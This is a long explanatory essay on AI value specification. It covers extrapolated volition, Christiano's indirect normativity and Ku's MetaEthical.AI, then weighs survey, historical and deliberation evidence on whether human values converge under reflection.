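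In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning about combining people's volitions. He had earlier pointed to Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which representatives of different views bargain. In the original version, a randomly chosen representative decides everything if they can't agree. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives great power to anyone who truly wants others to suffer. Suppose such people make up 1% of the population, and that for everyone else the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. The random choice is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else, so they would give up almost any share of the future to avoid it. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that anyone who could miss this problem, possibly including himself, was not reliable enough to carry out the proposal.

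### A person with unlimited time to think

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed using a person and an environment for them to think in, instead of the list of improvements. His proposal is an example of what Bostrom calls indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value in ideal conditions, rather than stating them directly.

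The first step is to describe a particular person's brain mathematically, in enough detail to determine how she would respond to anything she saw or heard. The second is to describe an imaginary environment in which she has an enormously powerful computer and as much time as she needs. She could use the computer to test arguments, learn any science that seemed relevant or create other people to talk to. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever utility function she would eventually write down.

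Nobody has to run this simulation, because the number a program would print is definite even if the program never runs, and an AI could estimate that number by studying the program. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI should choose the action with the highest expected utility, given its uncertainty about what that judgement would be.

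For example, an AI might be deciding whether to flood a valley to make a reservoir. It is sure that the woman would rate leaving the valley alone at 0.5, but thinks there is a 70% chance that she would rate flooding it at 0.6 and a 30% chance that she would rate it at 0. Flooding has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the AI leaves the valley alone, even though she would probably have preferred flooding. If the AI could find out her rating before choosing, the expected value would be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57. It therefore has a reason to investigate before doing something it cannot undo.

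Christiano suggests that the reflecting person could rate the AI's possible actions instead of whole worlds. Actions are closer to ordinary experience, and she might have to become a very different person to evaluate an entire world. Rating actions would also let her decide how to judge those with uncertain results. If she came to agree with Buchak that the worst outcomes deserve extra weight, her ratings could reflect that, although the AI would still average over its own uncertainty about her ratings. She would need to understand each action's consequences only as well as the AI does, because the AI can't act on consequences it doesn't foresee.

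This proposal needs detailed measurements of only one brain, and its result is a utility function because the person is asked to write one. A woman who finds law and music incomparable would have to write down some numbers for them, and the definition uses those numbers whether she discovered them or made them up. Her answer is final, so everything depends on her state of mind when she writes it. Other people's wishes count only if she decides that they should. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, described the proposal as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible consequences, but he did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI.

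### Finding the standards a brain already uses

June Ku, a programmer with a background in academic philosophy, wanted to extrapolate from a person's reasoning about values without also extrapolating all of that person's biases. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) introduced MetaEthical.AI, a program for an imaginary machine with unlimited computing power. The program's input is a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it.

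The program first looks for each brain's decision algorithm, which consists of beliefs, preferences, and rules for changing and acting on them. It needs a translation from brain states to algorithm states. Letting the brain run for a moment and then translating its new state must always give the same result as translating the old state and then letting the algorithm take one step. Otherwise, the translation does not describe what the brain is doing.

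Many algorithms could pass, so Ku needs further rules for choosing among them. Ku (2019) explains in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* that the best one describes the brain's workings compactly and accounts for as much of them as possible. It should also represent the person's beliefs as coherent and her decisions as sensible, given what she wants. The last two rules are a form of charity that comes from Ku, not from the scan, and they serve as the kind of assumption about rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer must make.

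The program then looks for higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to value or how to decide, such as the smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Ku first hoped to extract these preferences and apply them directly, but she came to think that brains are too messy for this. Her program therefore simulates every way the person might continue from now on and combines the resulting utility functions. It gives a continuation more weight if it is more likely, if its changes of value better satisfy the person's own higher-order preferences, and if he remains the same agent, which Ku calls "agential identity".

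The table shows how this might work for the smoker, with invented numbers and a final weight obtained by multiplying the other three.

| Continuation | Likelihood | Meets his own standards | Same agent | Final weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He thinks hard about what he values | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.162 | Health |
| He carries on without thinking about it | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.126 | Smoking |
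| An injury changes his personality | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 | Smoking |

Health outweighs smoking by 0.162 to 0.131. But hard thinking also changes people, so the first continuation might score 0.7 instead of 0.9 for being the same agent. Its final weight would then fall to 0.126, and smoking would outweigh health, even though only the measure of sameness has changed and his brain is the same in both cases.

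Ku's program combines different people's values by translating them into events in the world and then looking for a compromise. Her original version only ranked outcomes. A reader asked how it would choose between a certain middling outcome and a gamble with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes. Ku agreed that it couldn't make that choice and that the utility functions would have to rank gambles too. That would be a fairly simple fix, but without it, even a perfect brain scan and unlimited computing power would produce only ordinal utility.

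Another reader questioned whether a brain contains enough information about what its owner wants. A thermostat may have a spring that bends as the room warms and closes a switch. If the switch turns on an air conditioner, the thermostat keeps the room cool, but if it turns on a heater, the room keeps getting hotter. Examining the spring won't show which device the switch controls. Ku (2021) replied in *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* that people can think about things outside their heads by reasoning about what causes their sensations. A thermostat can't do this, which weakens the comparison. But working out which things satisfy a person's wants still requires knowledge of the world, so Ku's program starts with a model of both the brain and the world.

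### An unread digit

If *R* is as precise as a computer program and always gives one answer, the woman's brain today already determines *R*(*b*), although nobody has worked it out. Similarly, the millionth decimal place of pi was already 1 before Jean Guilloud and Martine Bouyer computed it in 1973. *R*(*b*) is not a forecast of what she will want, so it would be the same even if she died tomorrow without ever having reflected on anything.

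Arbital's account of extrapolated volition uses a similar idea to explain why changing people's opinions doesn't change what is right. On this account, what a person means by "right" at a given moment is the result of extrapolating the brain she has at that moment. A pill that made her enjoy cruelty would change what she wanted afterwards, but not that result, just as breaking a calculator doesn't change pi. However, finding the result would require measuring her brain as well as calculating, whereas finding a digit of pi requires only calculation.

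The comparison with pi fails if nobody has specified *R* uniquely. Pi is defined as the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, so mathematicians can prove that different ways of calculating it give the same digits. Ideal reflection has no comparable definition. If Yudkowsky's procedure and Christiano's gave different results for the same woman, both would be facts about her brain, but neither would be a mistake in calculating the other. "Her utility function" would not refer to either result until someone chose between them.

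A better comparison may be with a number that we know only to be between 3.14 and 3.15. Its first two decimal places must be 1 and 4, but it makes no sense to ask for the millionth. Likewise, every reasonable procedure may agree that Fred wants the box with the diamond, while other questions about what he wants have no answer until someone chooses a procedure.

Even a single procedure may fail to give one answer. A simulated person might keep thinking forever, or decide that she shouldn't write a utility function. Yudkowsky notes that because of quantum uncertainty, "no definite answer may exist even in principle". Fred's brain would then determine only a set of probabilities, such as 60% for one utility function and 40% for another.

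Being a fact about a brain is also too weak a requirement. Yudkowsky jokes about a procedure that involves replacing Fred with an imaginary potted plant and interpreting the waving of its leaves. This procedure could be precise too, but we would learn nothing about Fred from it. *R*(*b*) is his utility function in an interesting sense only if different brains can give different results, and those differences come from what the brains' owners believe and care about.

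### Who chooses the process

One objection is that *R* already contains the ethical judgments. A brain scan does not show how long someone should think, which of her wishes about herself should count, or how to combine her values with other people's. Yudkowsky accepts part of this, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", but he has several replies.

The extrapolation procedure can improve itself. Asking which procedure ideal reflection would favour is circular, so we can instead ask what Fred would mean by wisdom if he knew more, then what that better-informed Fred would mean after more thought, and so on. This may remove many of the designers' mistakes, but not their influence, because different starting procedures could lead to different final procedures, each of which meets its own criteria. Yudkowsky thinks that would be acceptable as long as all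 of them led to a good world, but someone needs a standard for a good world to judge whether they do.

He also wants to limit how much the designers can choose. If their first procedure gives an unacceptable result, he would let them try perhaps three in all. Choosing among three possibilities takes about 1.6 bits of information (2^1.6 ≈ 3), a tiny influence on the future compared with writing a utility function by hand. Arbital's account warns against trying a dozen definitions, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws nobody could see. The limit is sensible, but it applies only to choices among the procedures the designers have thought of, and most of their influence comes from deciding which procedures to consider.

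A further reply is that people who disagree about the answer can still agree on a method. Two scientists with different estimates of an electron's mass can both accept an experiment, and would rather program an AI to weigh the evidence than build in either estimate. This is a good reason for people with different moral views to cooperate. But the scientists agree on the method because they think the electron has a mass to measure. People who doubt that reflection has a unique result lack that reason to consider one procedure more accurate than another.

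The choice matters most when a procedure gives an answer that seems monstrous. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80% of people would be selfish after extrapolation and would allow anyone with enough computing power to create and torture conscious beings. He would rely on the Last Judge to stop the AI rather than write a list of rights into the starting procedure, because he expects that at least three of any ten rights he wrote would be wrong. Someone who is certain that torture is wrong, whatever anyone would conclude, could reasonably think this gives the procedure too much authority and doesn't protect the victims enough.

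Ku tries to put fewer assumptions into *R* by taking each person's standards from that person's brain, and says the program is neutral about what those standards are. One reader preferred Christiano's proposal because it assumes less about what morality is. Both proposals still make ethical assumptions, Ku's in the rules for interpreting a brain and weighting its continuations, and Christiano's in the choice of the person and her surroundings.

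The objection shows that nobody could discover a person's extrapolated utility function just by examining her brain, but it doesn't show that the choice of *R* is arbitrary. Fred has good reason to prefer a procedure that finds his diamond over one that reads a plant's leaves. But where he has no reason to prefer one procedure over another, choosing one for him means deciding part of what he wants.

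### Reflection that goes wrong

Ku's main criticism of Christiano is about what would happen to the person in the imaginary environment. Nobody has ever spent thousands of years alone with an unlimited computer, and Ku suggests that the simulated person might never escape their moral blind spots, might slowly go mad, or might become a different person whose values no longer represent the original's.

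Small risks would add up. If each simulated year had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the woman's values in a way she would now reject, her chance of getting through 1,000 years without such a change would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. After 10,000 years, it would be less than 1 in 20,000. Like the altruist whom a novel turned into an egoist, she might not notice anything wrong.

A defender of Christiano could design the environment to prevent this. A fresh copy of the woman could think for a week and then leave notes for the next copy, who would also start from her present brain, so changes could build up only through the notes. Many copies could work separately, and the definition could ignore any result that most of them rejected. These precautions would probably help with madness and random drift, but much less with blind spots, because every copy would start with the same ones. They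 also limit how far she can develop, because an insight that takes years of experience to understand might not fit into a week and a set of notes.

Ku compares such precautions to the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to save a mistaken theory of the planets. She would rather identify the part of a person that reasons about values and extrapolate only from that. But since she gave up extracting people's standards directly, her program also has to simulate whole brains, including their biases. The problem remains, but the program tries to give the bad simulations less weight.

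To do that, the program has to recognise distortions. Ku defines a distortion as a change of value that does not come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards, such as one caused by noise, bias or mere association. A reader objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste. For example, a man might come to love his stepdaughter simply because they live in the same house. If he had no prior standard that called for this, Ku's definition seems to count his love as a distortion, although he may regard it as the best thing that ever happened to him. If he does have a standard that approves of love that grows in this way, the result depends on whether the program finds it in his brain and how charitably it interprets what it finds.

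### Acting on an answer nobody has worked out

A precise and sane process would still be useless if nobody could learn anything about its result. Christiano's simulation would take far too long to run. Ku's program relies on finding the shortest description of a brain's behaviour, which no computer can do in every case. She thinks an approximation could replace that step, but admits that the rest might still take an absurdly long time. The simulations might also be conscious. Yudkowsky wants to predict people without creating new ones, and he worries that this restriction could make some predictions systematically wrong.

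The best reply is that a utility function can guide decisions before anyone has calculated it, as in the example of the valley. We already act on other people's volitions without calculating them. Someone who finds no orange juice in the fridge for her friend may bring lemonade instead, without simulating the friend's brain. Yudkowsky adds that groups may be easier to predict than individuals. An AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would support something after reflection, but have little idea which people they were.

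But a prediction needs evidence, and nobody has ever seen the result of an ideal reflection. Before 1973, a gambler could only have given each digit a 10% chance of being pi's millionth decimal place, but mathematicians could do better because they could test their methods on thousands of known digits. Researchers could test short extrapolations by predicting what people will want after learning certain facts and thinking for a month, then checking whether they were right. They can't test predictions of what someone would want after a thousand years, so an AI's confidence in those would come almost entirely from its assumptions.

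An AI could therefore rely on extrapolation most safely over short distances, where it would mostly confirm what we already expect, for example that people want the diamond and not the empty box, and do not want to drink poison. Over longer distances, Yudkowsky's hope of predicting groups better than individuals depends on how similar people's volitions are. A group may be predictable even when its members are not if chance differences between people cancel out, but adding more people will not help if small differences grow as people reflect.

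## Whether human values converge over long futures

Small differences between people's values could shrink or grow as people reflect. If they shrank to almost nothing, we could define humanity's utility function as the one everyone would end up with. People who hope for this often confuse ideal convergence, the claim that people would agree if each of them reflected well, with actual convergence, the claim that people's values will in fact settle over time.

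Human values could converge in practice even if they would not converge under ideal reflection, and the reverse is also possible. An empire could conquer the world and teach its values to every child, and within a few generations everyone might agree, even if free and careful thought would have led them in different directions. Or people might be capable of reaching agreement after a thousand years of good reflection, but never do that reflection.

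### Agreement without reflection

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives an example of values that changed under pressure. In the nineteenth century the Mormon Church defended polygamy as part of its religion, and the US government pressed it to give up the practice. In 1890 the church's president announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

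A set of values can also come to dominate without anyone changing their mind. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people who care about the distant future are likely to save more, so they may eventually own most of the world's wealth. If they start with 1% of it, and their wealth grows by 3% a year while everyone else's grows by 2%, they will own 57% after 500 years. If we judged the world's values by how its money was spent, they would seem to be converging.

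Even when people argue, they may come to agree for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, lists several, including clever rhetoric, fear of standing out and unequal power between the people arguing. He cites a 1930s experiment in which Muzafer Sherif showed people a spot of light in a dark room and asked how far it moved. Their answers differed widely when they were alone but converged in groups. The light was not moving, so there was no real distance for them to converge on.

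Agreement can also last because nobody can undo it, which is called lock-in. A government that controlled every school, or enforced its laws with machines whose goals never changed, could preserve one generation's values long after people would otherwise have rejected them on reflection.

Actual convergence is weak evidence of ideal convergence, because power, selection and conformity can also make values settle. Suppose we initially give ideal convergence a 50% chance of being true. Suppose also that values have a 90% chance of settling if it is true and a 70% chance if it is false. Seeing values settle should then raise our confidence in ideal convergence only from 50% to 56%.

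### Two ways reflection could go

A simple model helps to show what is at stake. Let *w* be the weight a person gives to a stranger's interests compared with those of her own child, where 0 means that strangers don't count and 1 means that they count equally. Each round of reflection replaces *w* with a new weight, *w*′. One possible rule is

*w*′ = *w* + *k*(0.7 − *w*),

where *k* is the speed of reflection, which is more than 0 and at most 1. If *k* is 0.5, someone who starts at 0.1 moves to 0.4, then 0.55, then 0.625. Someone who starts at 0.9 moves to 0.8, then 0.75, then 0.725. The gap between them halves each time, and everyone ends at 0.7 wherever they began.

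Another possible rule is

*w*′ = *w* + *k*·*w*(1 − *w*)(*w* − 0.5).

Here the change is negative for anyone between 0 and 0.5 and positive for anyone between 0.5 and 1. If *k* is 1, two people who start at 0.45 and 0.55 are at about 0.44 and 0.56 after one round. After ten rounds they are at 0.14 and 0.86, and after twenty they are within a thousandth of 0 and 1. Each finds that more thought confirms her view, and neither has misapplied the rule.

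A single society could easily mistake the second rule for the first. If all its members start above 0.5, they all end at 1 and may conclude that reflection leads everyone there. They would need to meet someone who started at 0.4 to learn that it doesn't.

Conformity would produce a third pattern. If each person moves towards the average of their own group, a group whose members start at 0.2 and 0.4 will settle at 0.3, while one whose members start at 0.6 and 0.8 will settle at 0.7. Each of Sherif's groups similarly settled on its own answer.

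To tell these processes apart, researchers would need people who start with very different views and groups that have no contact with one another. Separate groups would end up in the same place under the first rule, near their own starting averages under conformity, and further apart under the second rule if they started on opposite sides of 0.5. Researchers could also argue someone out of the view she had settled on, then see whether further reflection brought her back. Under the first rule it always would. Under the second, a person at 1 would return if talked down to 0.8, but not if talked down to 0.4.

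Nobody has run such an experiment for long enough to answer the question, and real values involve far more than one number. But some historical and experimental evidence is relevant.

### The spread of liberal values

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, makes the best-known case that history reveals something like the first rule. He defends moral realism, the view that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks. He uses "liberal" values to mean treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion.

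Huemer argues that societies have moved towards these values for centuries. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are today. Governments have largely given up judicial torture, and many have given up their empires.

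Huemer doubts that biology can explain why liberal values have spread. Americans did not lose a gene for racism in the 1960s, when segregation laws ended. Separate economic or political causes might explain each change, but it would then be a remarkable coincidence that the changes all fit one moral outlook. Huemer thinks liberal values have spread because they are correct. He compares this with astronomy, where people in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela now give the same account of how the Earth formed because they have all learned the truth.

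Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the changes coincided because they influenced one another. For example, Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Lucretia Mott met in 1840 at an anti-slavery convention in London that refused to seat women as delegates. Eight years later they helped organise the first women's rights convention in the United States. Hopster adds that societies developed similar technologies and economies, learned from the same disasters, and needed norms that let large numbers of strangers cooperate. People also noticed inconsistencies in their own views, which they could do whether or not there are moral truths. Sauer takes a similar position in *Moral Teleology*, arguing that moral realism cannot account for moral progress.

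The philosopher Bernard Williams accepted in 1985 that ethical views might converge. In science, the best explanation of convergence can be that views were guided by how things really are, but Williams denied that this would be the best explanation in ethics. Hassan concludes that realists need a detailed history showing that people changed their minds for good reasons. That seems right, and the history is mixed. Abolitionists did offer good arguments, but many countries gave up slave trading because Britain pressed them to.

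We also choose the examples by our own values, which we learned from the society that this history produced, so past values seem to have been heading towards ours. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone with different standards could list changes for the worse. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year.

Even if the progress is real, its causes may not help resolve the questions that remain. Enslaved people, women and colonised peoples protested and organised on their own behalf, but chickens can't, and neither can people who will exist only if we create them. Huemer's evidence makes it plausible that reflection helped to discredit slavery and torture. But it comes from societies that traded with, conquered and copied one another, so it can't show whether they would have reached the same values separately.

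### Four decades of surveys

Recent survey evidence, however, suggests that values have diverged between countries. In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They compared countries' average answers to 40 questions and found that the averages had spread apart on 27 of them. The overall trend was modest, with a median correlation of 0.28 between survey date and variation between countries. But variation rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience.

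Most of this came from a growing gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Within regions, countries became more alike. Growing richer did not have the same effect everywhere. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

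Huemer could reply that Canada and Hong Kong are moving in the same direction at different speeds. Under the first rule, suppose two societies both start at 0.2 and are heading for 0.7, but one has a *k* of 0.5 and the other a *k* of 0.1. The gap between them grows to 0.20, 0.28 and 0.30 over the first three rounds, then shrinks to about 0.02 after thirty. The forty years of divergence could therefore be an early stage of a long convergence, and the spread between countries did grow more slowly in the later surveys.

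This reply does not work for every question. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. No single target can explain both changes, because Australia's target would have to be 18% or less and Pakistan's 49% or more.

However, these are changes in what people say, and the survey doesn't record how much thought they gave their answers. People may value obedience more when their circumstances make it more useful. The results count against the claim that wealth and global contact are already making values more similar around the world. They are much weaker evidence about what Australians and Pakistanis would think after reflecting well.

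### Bringing people together to deliberate

Studies of deliberation come closer to testing reflection. In 2019, James Fishkin, Larry Diamond and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. The voters read balanced briefing papers, questioned experts and discussed five major political issues in small, mixed groups with moderators. Afterwards, Republicans and Democrats were closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and disliked each other less. A comparison group that did not attend changed much less.

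In 2005 Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie arranged for about sixty people in Colorado to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. They put residents of liberal Boulder in separate groups from residents of conservative Colorado Springs. After talking, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in the answers members gave privately. Views within each group had also become more similar.

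Both results are real, and they probably differ because of who took part and how the organisers ran the discussions. The Colorado groups moved much as the second rule predicts, but they may also have moved because like-minded people tend to hear more arguments for the view they already share. In the mixed groups, good arguments and simple conformity would both have narrowed the gap. Because the issues were political, some people may have changed their minds about facts but not their values.

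Deliberation sometimes helps people agree on what their dispute is about. In 2013, Christian List and colleagues found that people's rankings of policies fitted a single shared scale, such as left to right, more closely after they had deliberated. This can make compromise easier, but people at opposite ends of the scale still want different things.

None of these studies lasted more than a few days. Professional philosophers reflect for decades, and they have not converged on a moral theory. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2020, roughly a third favoured judging acts by their consequences, a third by duties and a third by the character they express. Philosophers may have learned their views from different teachers, and many of them would agree about most practical cases. But if reflection tended strongly to lead people to one theory, we might expect more agreement among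 those who spend their careers on the arguments.

### Hopes for a long reflection

Derek Parfit thought it was too early to give up hope of moral agreement. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that until recently few people had studied ethics without religious assumptions, and that "it is not irrational to have high hopes". In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that three rival moral theories, properly developed, support the same principles, as if their defenders had been climbing one mountain from different sides. He also claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences.

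This is a claim of ideal convergence. Parfit believed that we can recognise moral truths by thinking about them, and he saw that this would be hard to defend if people still disagreed deeply in ideal conditions. The claim is difficult to test because of its last condition. If two people still disagree after a lifetime of study, Parfit can say that something must be distorting the judgement of at least one of them. Unless we can identify the distortion without first knowing who is right, no disagreement could count as evidence against the claim.

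Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed giving people time to find out whether their values converge. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then spend perhaps centuries in a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. The proposal does not assume that everyone will agree in the end, since people could also use the time to discover which questions still divide them.

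The economist Robin Hanson objected that it would take a powerful world government to stop everyone from acting early. Such a government might lock in its own values, the outcome the reflection was meant to prevent. MacAskill acknowledges a similar paradox in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), that keeping values open to change may require making some institutions permanent. He favours keeping many cultures and political experiments going. That would also make any eventual agreement more informative, because if agreement came from a single worldwide conversation, no one could tell whether values had converged or people had merely conformed.

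### Reasons for doubt

MacAskill has since come to doubt that most people would converge even in good conditions. He and Moorhouse think it unlikely that people would both reach the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it, even if no one reasoned badly.

People today agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure malaria. But once disease and poverty are gone, the first may want to create beings who feel constant bliss and desire almost nothing, an outcome the second would consider nearly worthless.

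We have also done very little reflecting so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people to walkers who set off from one spot in different directions. The walkers are still close together after ten metres, but this is no reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles. Suppose each step of reflection moves a person one unit in a random direction. The typical distance between two people who started together grows with the square root of the number of steps, so they will be about 14 units apart after 100 steps and about 141 after 10,000.

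The comparison assumes that the walkers move independently, whereas people read the same books and hear the same arguments. If the walkers' steps had a correlation of 0.98, the typical gap after 10,000 steps would be 20 instead of 141, but it would still keep growing. Only a pull towards a particular place, like the pull towards 0.7 in the first rule, would keep the gap within a fixed limit.

If moral realism is correct, moral truth might pull people's values together. But Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the truth would seem so strange to most people that they would refuse to act on it, or avoid learning it. If there is no such truth, they see no reason why people with different starting points would agree on every detail. Two people might both decide that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which of the countless possible experiences are most pleasant. They might also prefer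 different ways of reflecting.

Joe Carlsmith raises a similar worry by a different argument in his 2024 essay "An Even Deeper Atheism". Yudkowsky and others had argued that an AI whose values differed only slightly from ours might create a future we would find worthless, because slightly different goals lead to very different outcomes when pursued to the extreme. Carlsmith points out that the same argument applies between people. If it is sound, one person's ideal future might be nearly worthless to another, and trusting human beings in general would be little safer than trusting the AI. He treats this as a serious possibility but does not claim to have shown that people differ that much.

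How much a difference in values matters also depends on whether people care less about each extra unit of something as they get more of it. Suppose Ann gives pleasure a weight of 0.6 and achievement 0.4, Ben does the reverse, and Ann alone decides how to divide 10 units of resources between them. If value rises in proportion to resources, Ann spends everything on pleasure. Ben then gets a value of 4 instead of the 6 his own plan would have given him, a loss of a third. If value rises with the square root of resources, Ann spends about 6.9 units on pleasure and 3.1 on achievement, and Ben loses only about 8% compared with his own plan.

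For this reason Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in compromise than in convergence. People who want an ordinary happy society could have our galaxy, and people who want as much happiness as possible could have the others. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted without changing its values. Two groups that both want every galaxy would gain much less from such a deal, and a group that threatened to do what others hate could make everyone worse off. Partly because of these arguments, MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10% of what it could be, up from less than 1%. Even a successful compromise would leave humanity with several utility functions and an agreement between them.

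### Agreement at a high level of abstraction

People may already share values if we describe those values broadly enough. *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* gives the example of one person who loves pizza and hates seafood and another with the opposite tastes. Both want a world in which people can eat food they enjoy. The essay suggests that if we describe preferences even more generally, most people might want the same thing, such as human flourishing.

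Part of the argument is that general descriptions distinguish fewer possibilities, so different detailed preferences can become the same general one. This is true, but it also makes the agreement less impressive. There are only two ways to rank two outcomes without ties, but 720 ways to rank six, so two people who chose their rankings at random would agree half the time about two outcomes and almost never about six.

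In the discussion of the essay, a reader objected that he cares about real actions, not abstract ones. He argued that nearly everyone would accept the instruction to make the world good instead of bad, but people who disagree completely about which worlds are good will also disagree completely about how to carry it out. The author replied that some general categories don't depend on what we value. For example, anyone who studies the motions of enough particles may discover that they form two bodies orbiting each other. If people's values are about categories like these, people can't each define the categories to suit themselves.

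The author offered a small model with six detailed outcomes, *a* to *f*. The general category X contains *a*, *b* and *c*, and Y contains *d*, *e* and *f*. One person likes *a* best, then *b*, then *c*, and another has the reverse order. Both much prefer all three to anything in Y, so they agree on X, and *b* is an obvious compromise.

The agreement rules out half of the outcomes. But the two people had to look at the details again to find *b*, and a preference for X over Y doesn't guarantee that the details will be as favorable. Suppose the first person's utilities are 10 for *a*, 0 for *b*, −7 for *c* and 0 for everything in Y. If the outcomes within each category are equally likely, X has an average utility of (10 + 0 − 7)/3 = 1, so she still prefers X. Yet someone who knew only that preference might give her *c*, the worst of the six outcomes for her.

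"Flourishing" works the same way. People who agree that they want it can probably also agree to prevent famine and torture, because almost everyone's idea of flourishing excludes them. But they would have to say what they mean by the word to decide whether to fill a galaxy with blissful minds that want nothing or with people who struggle to achieve difficult things, and then they would disagree again.
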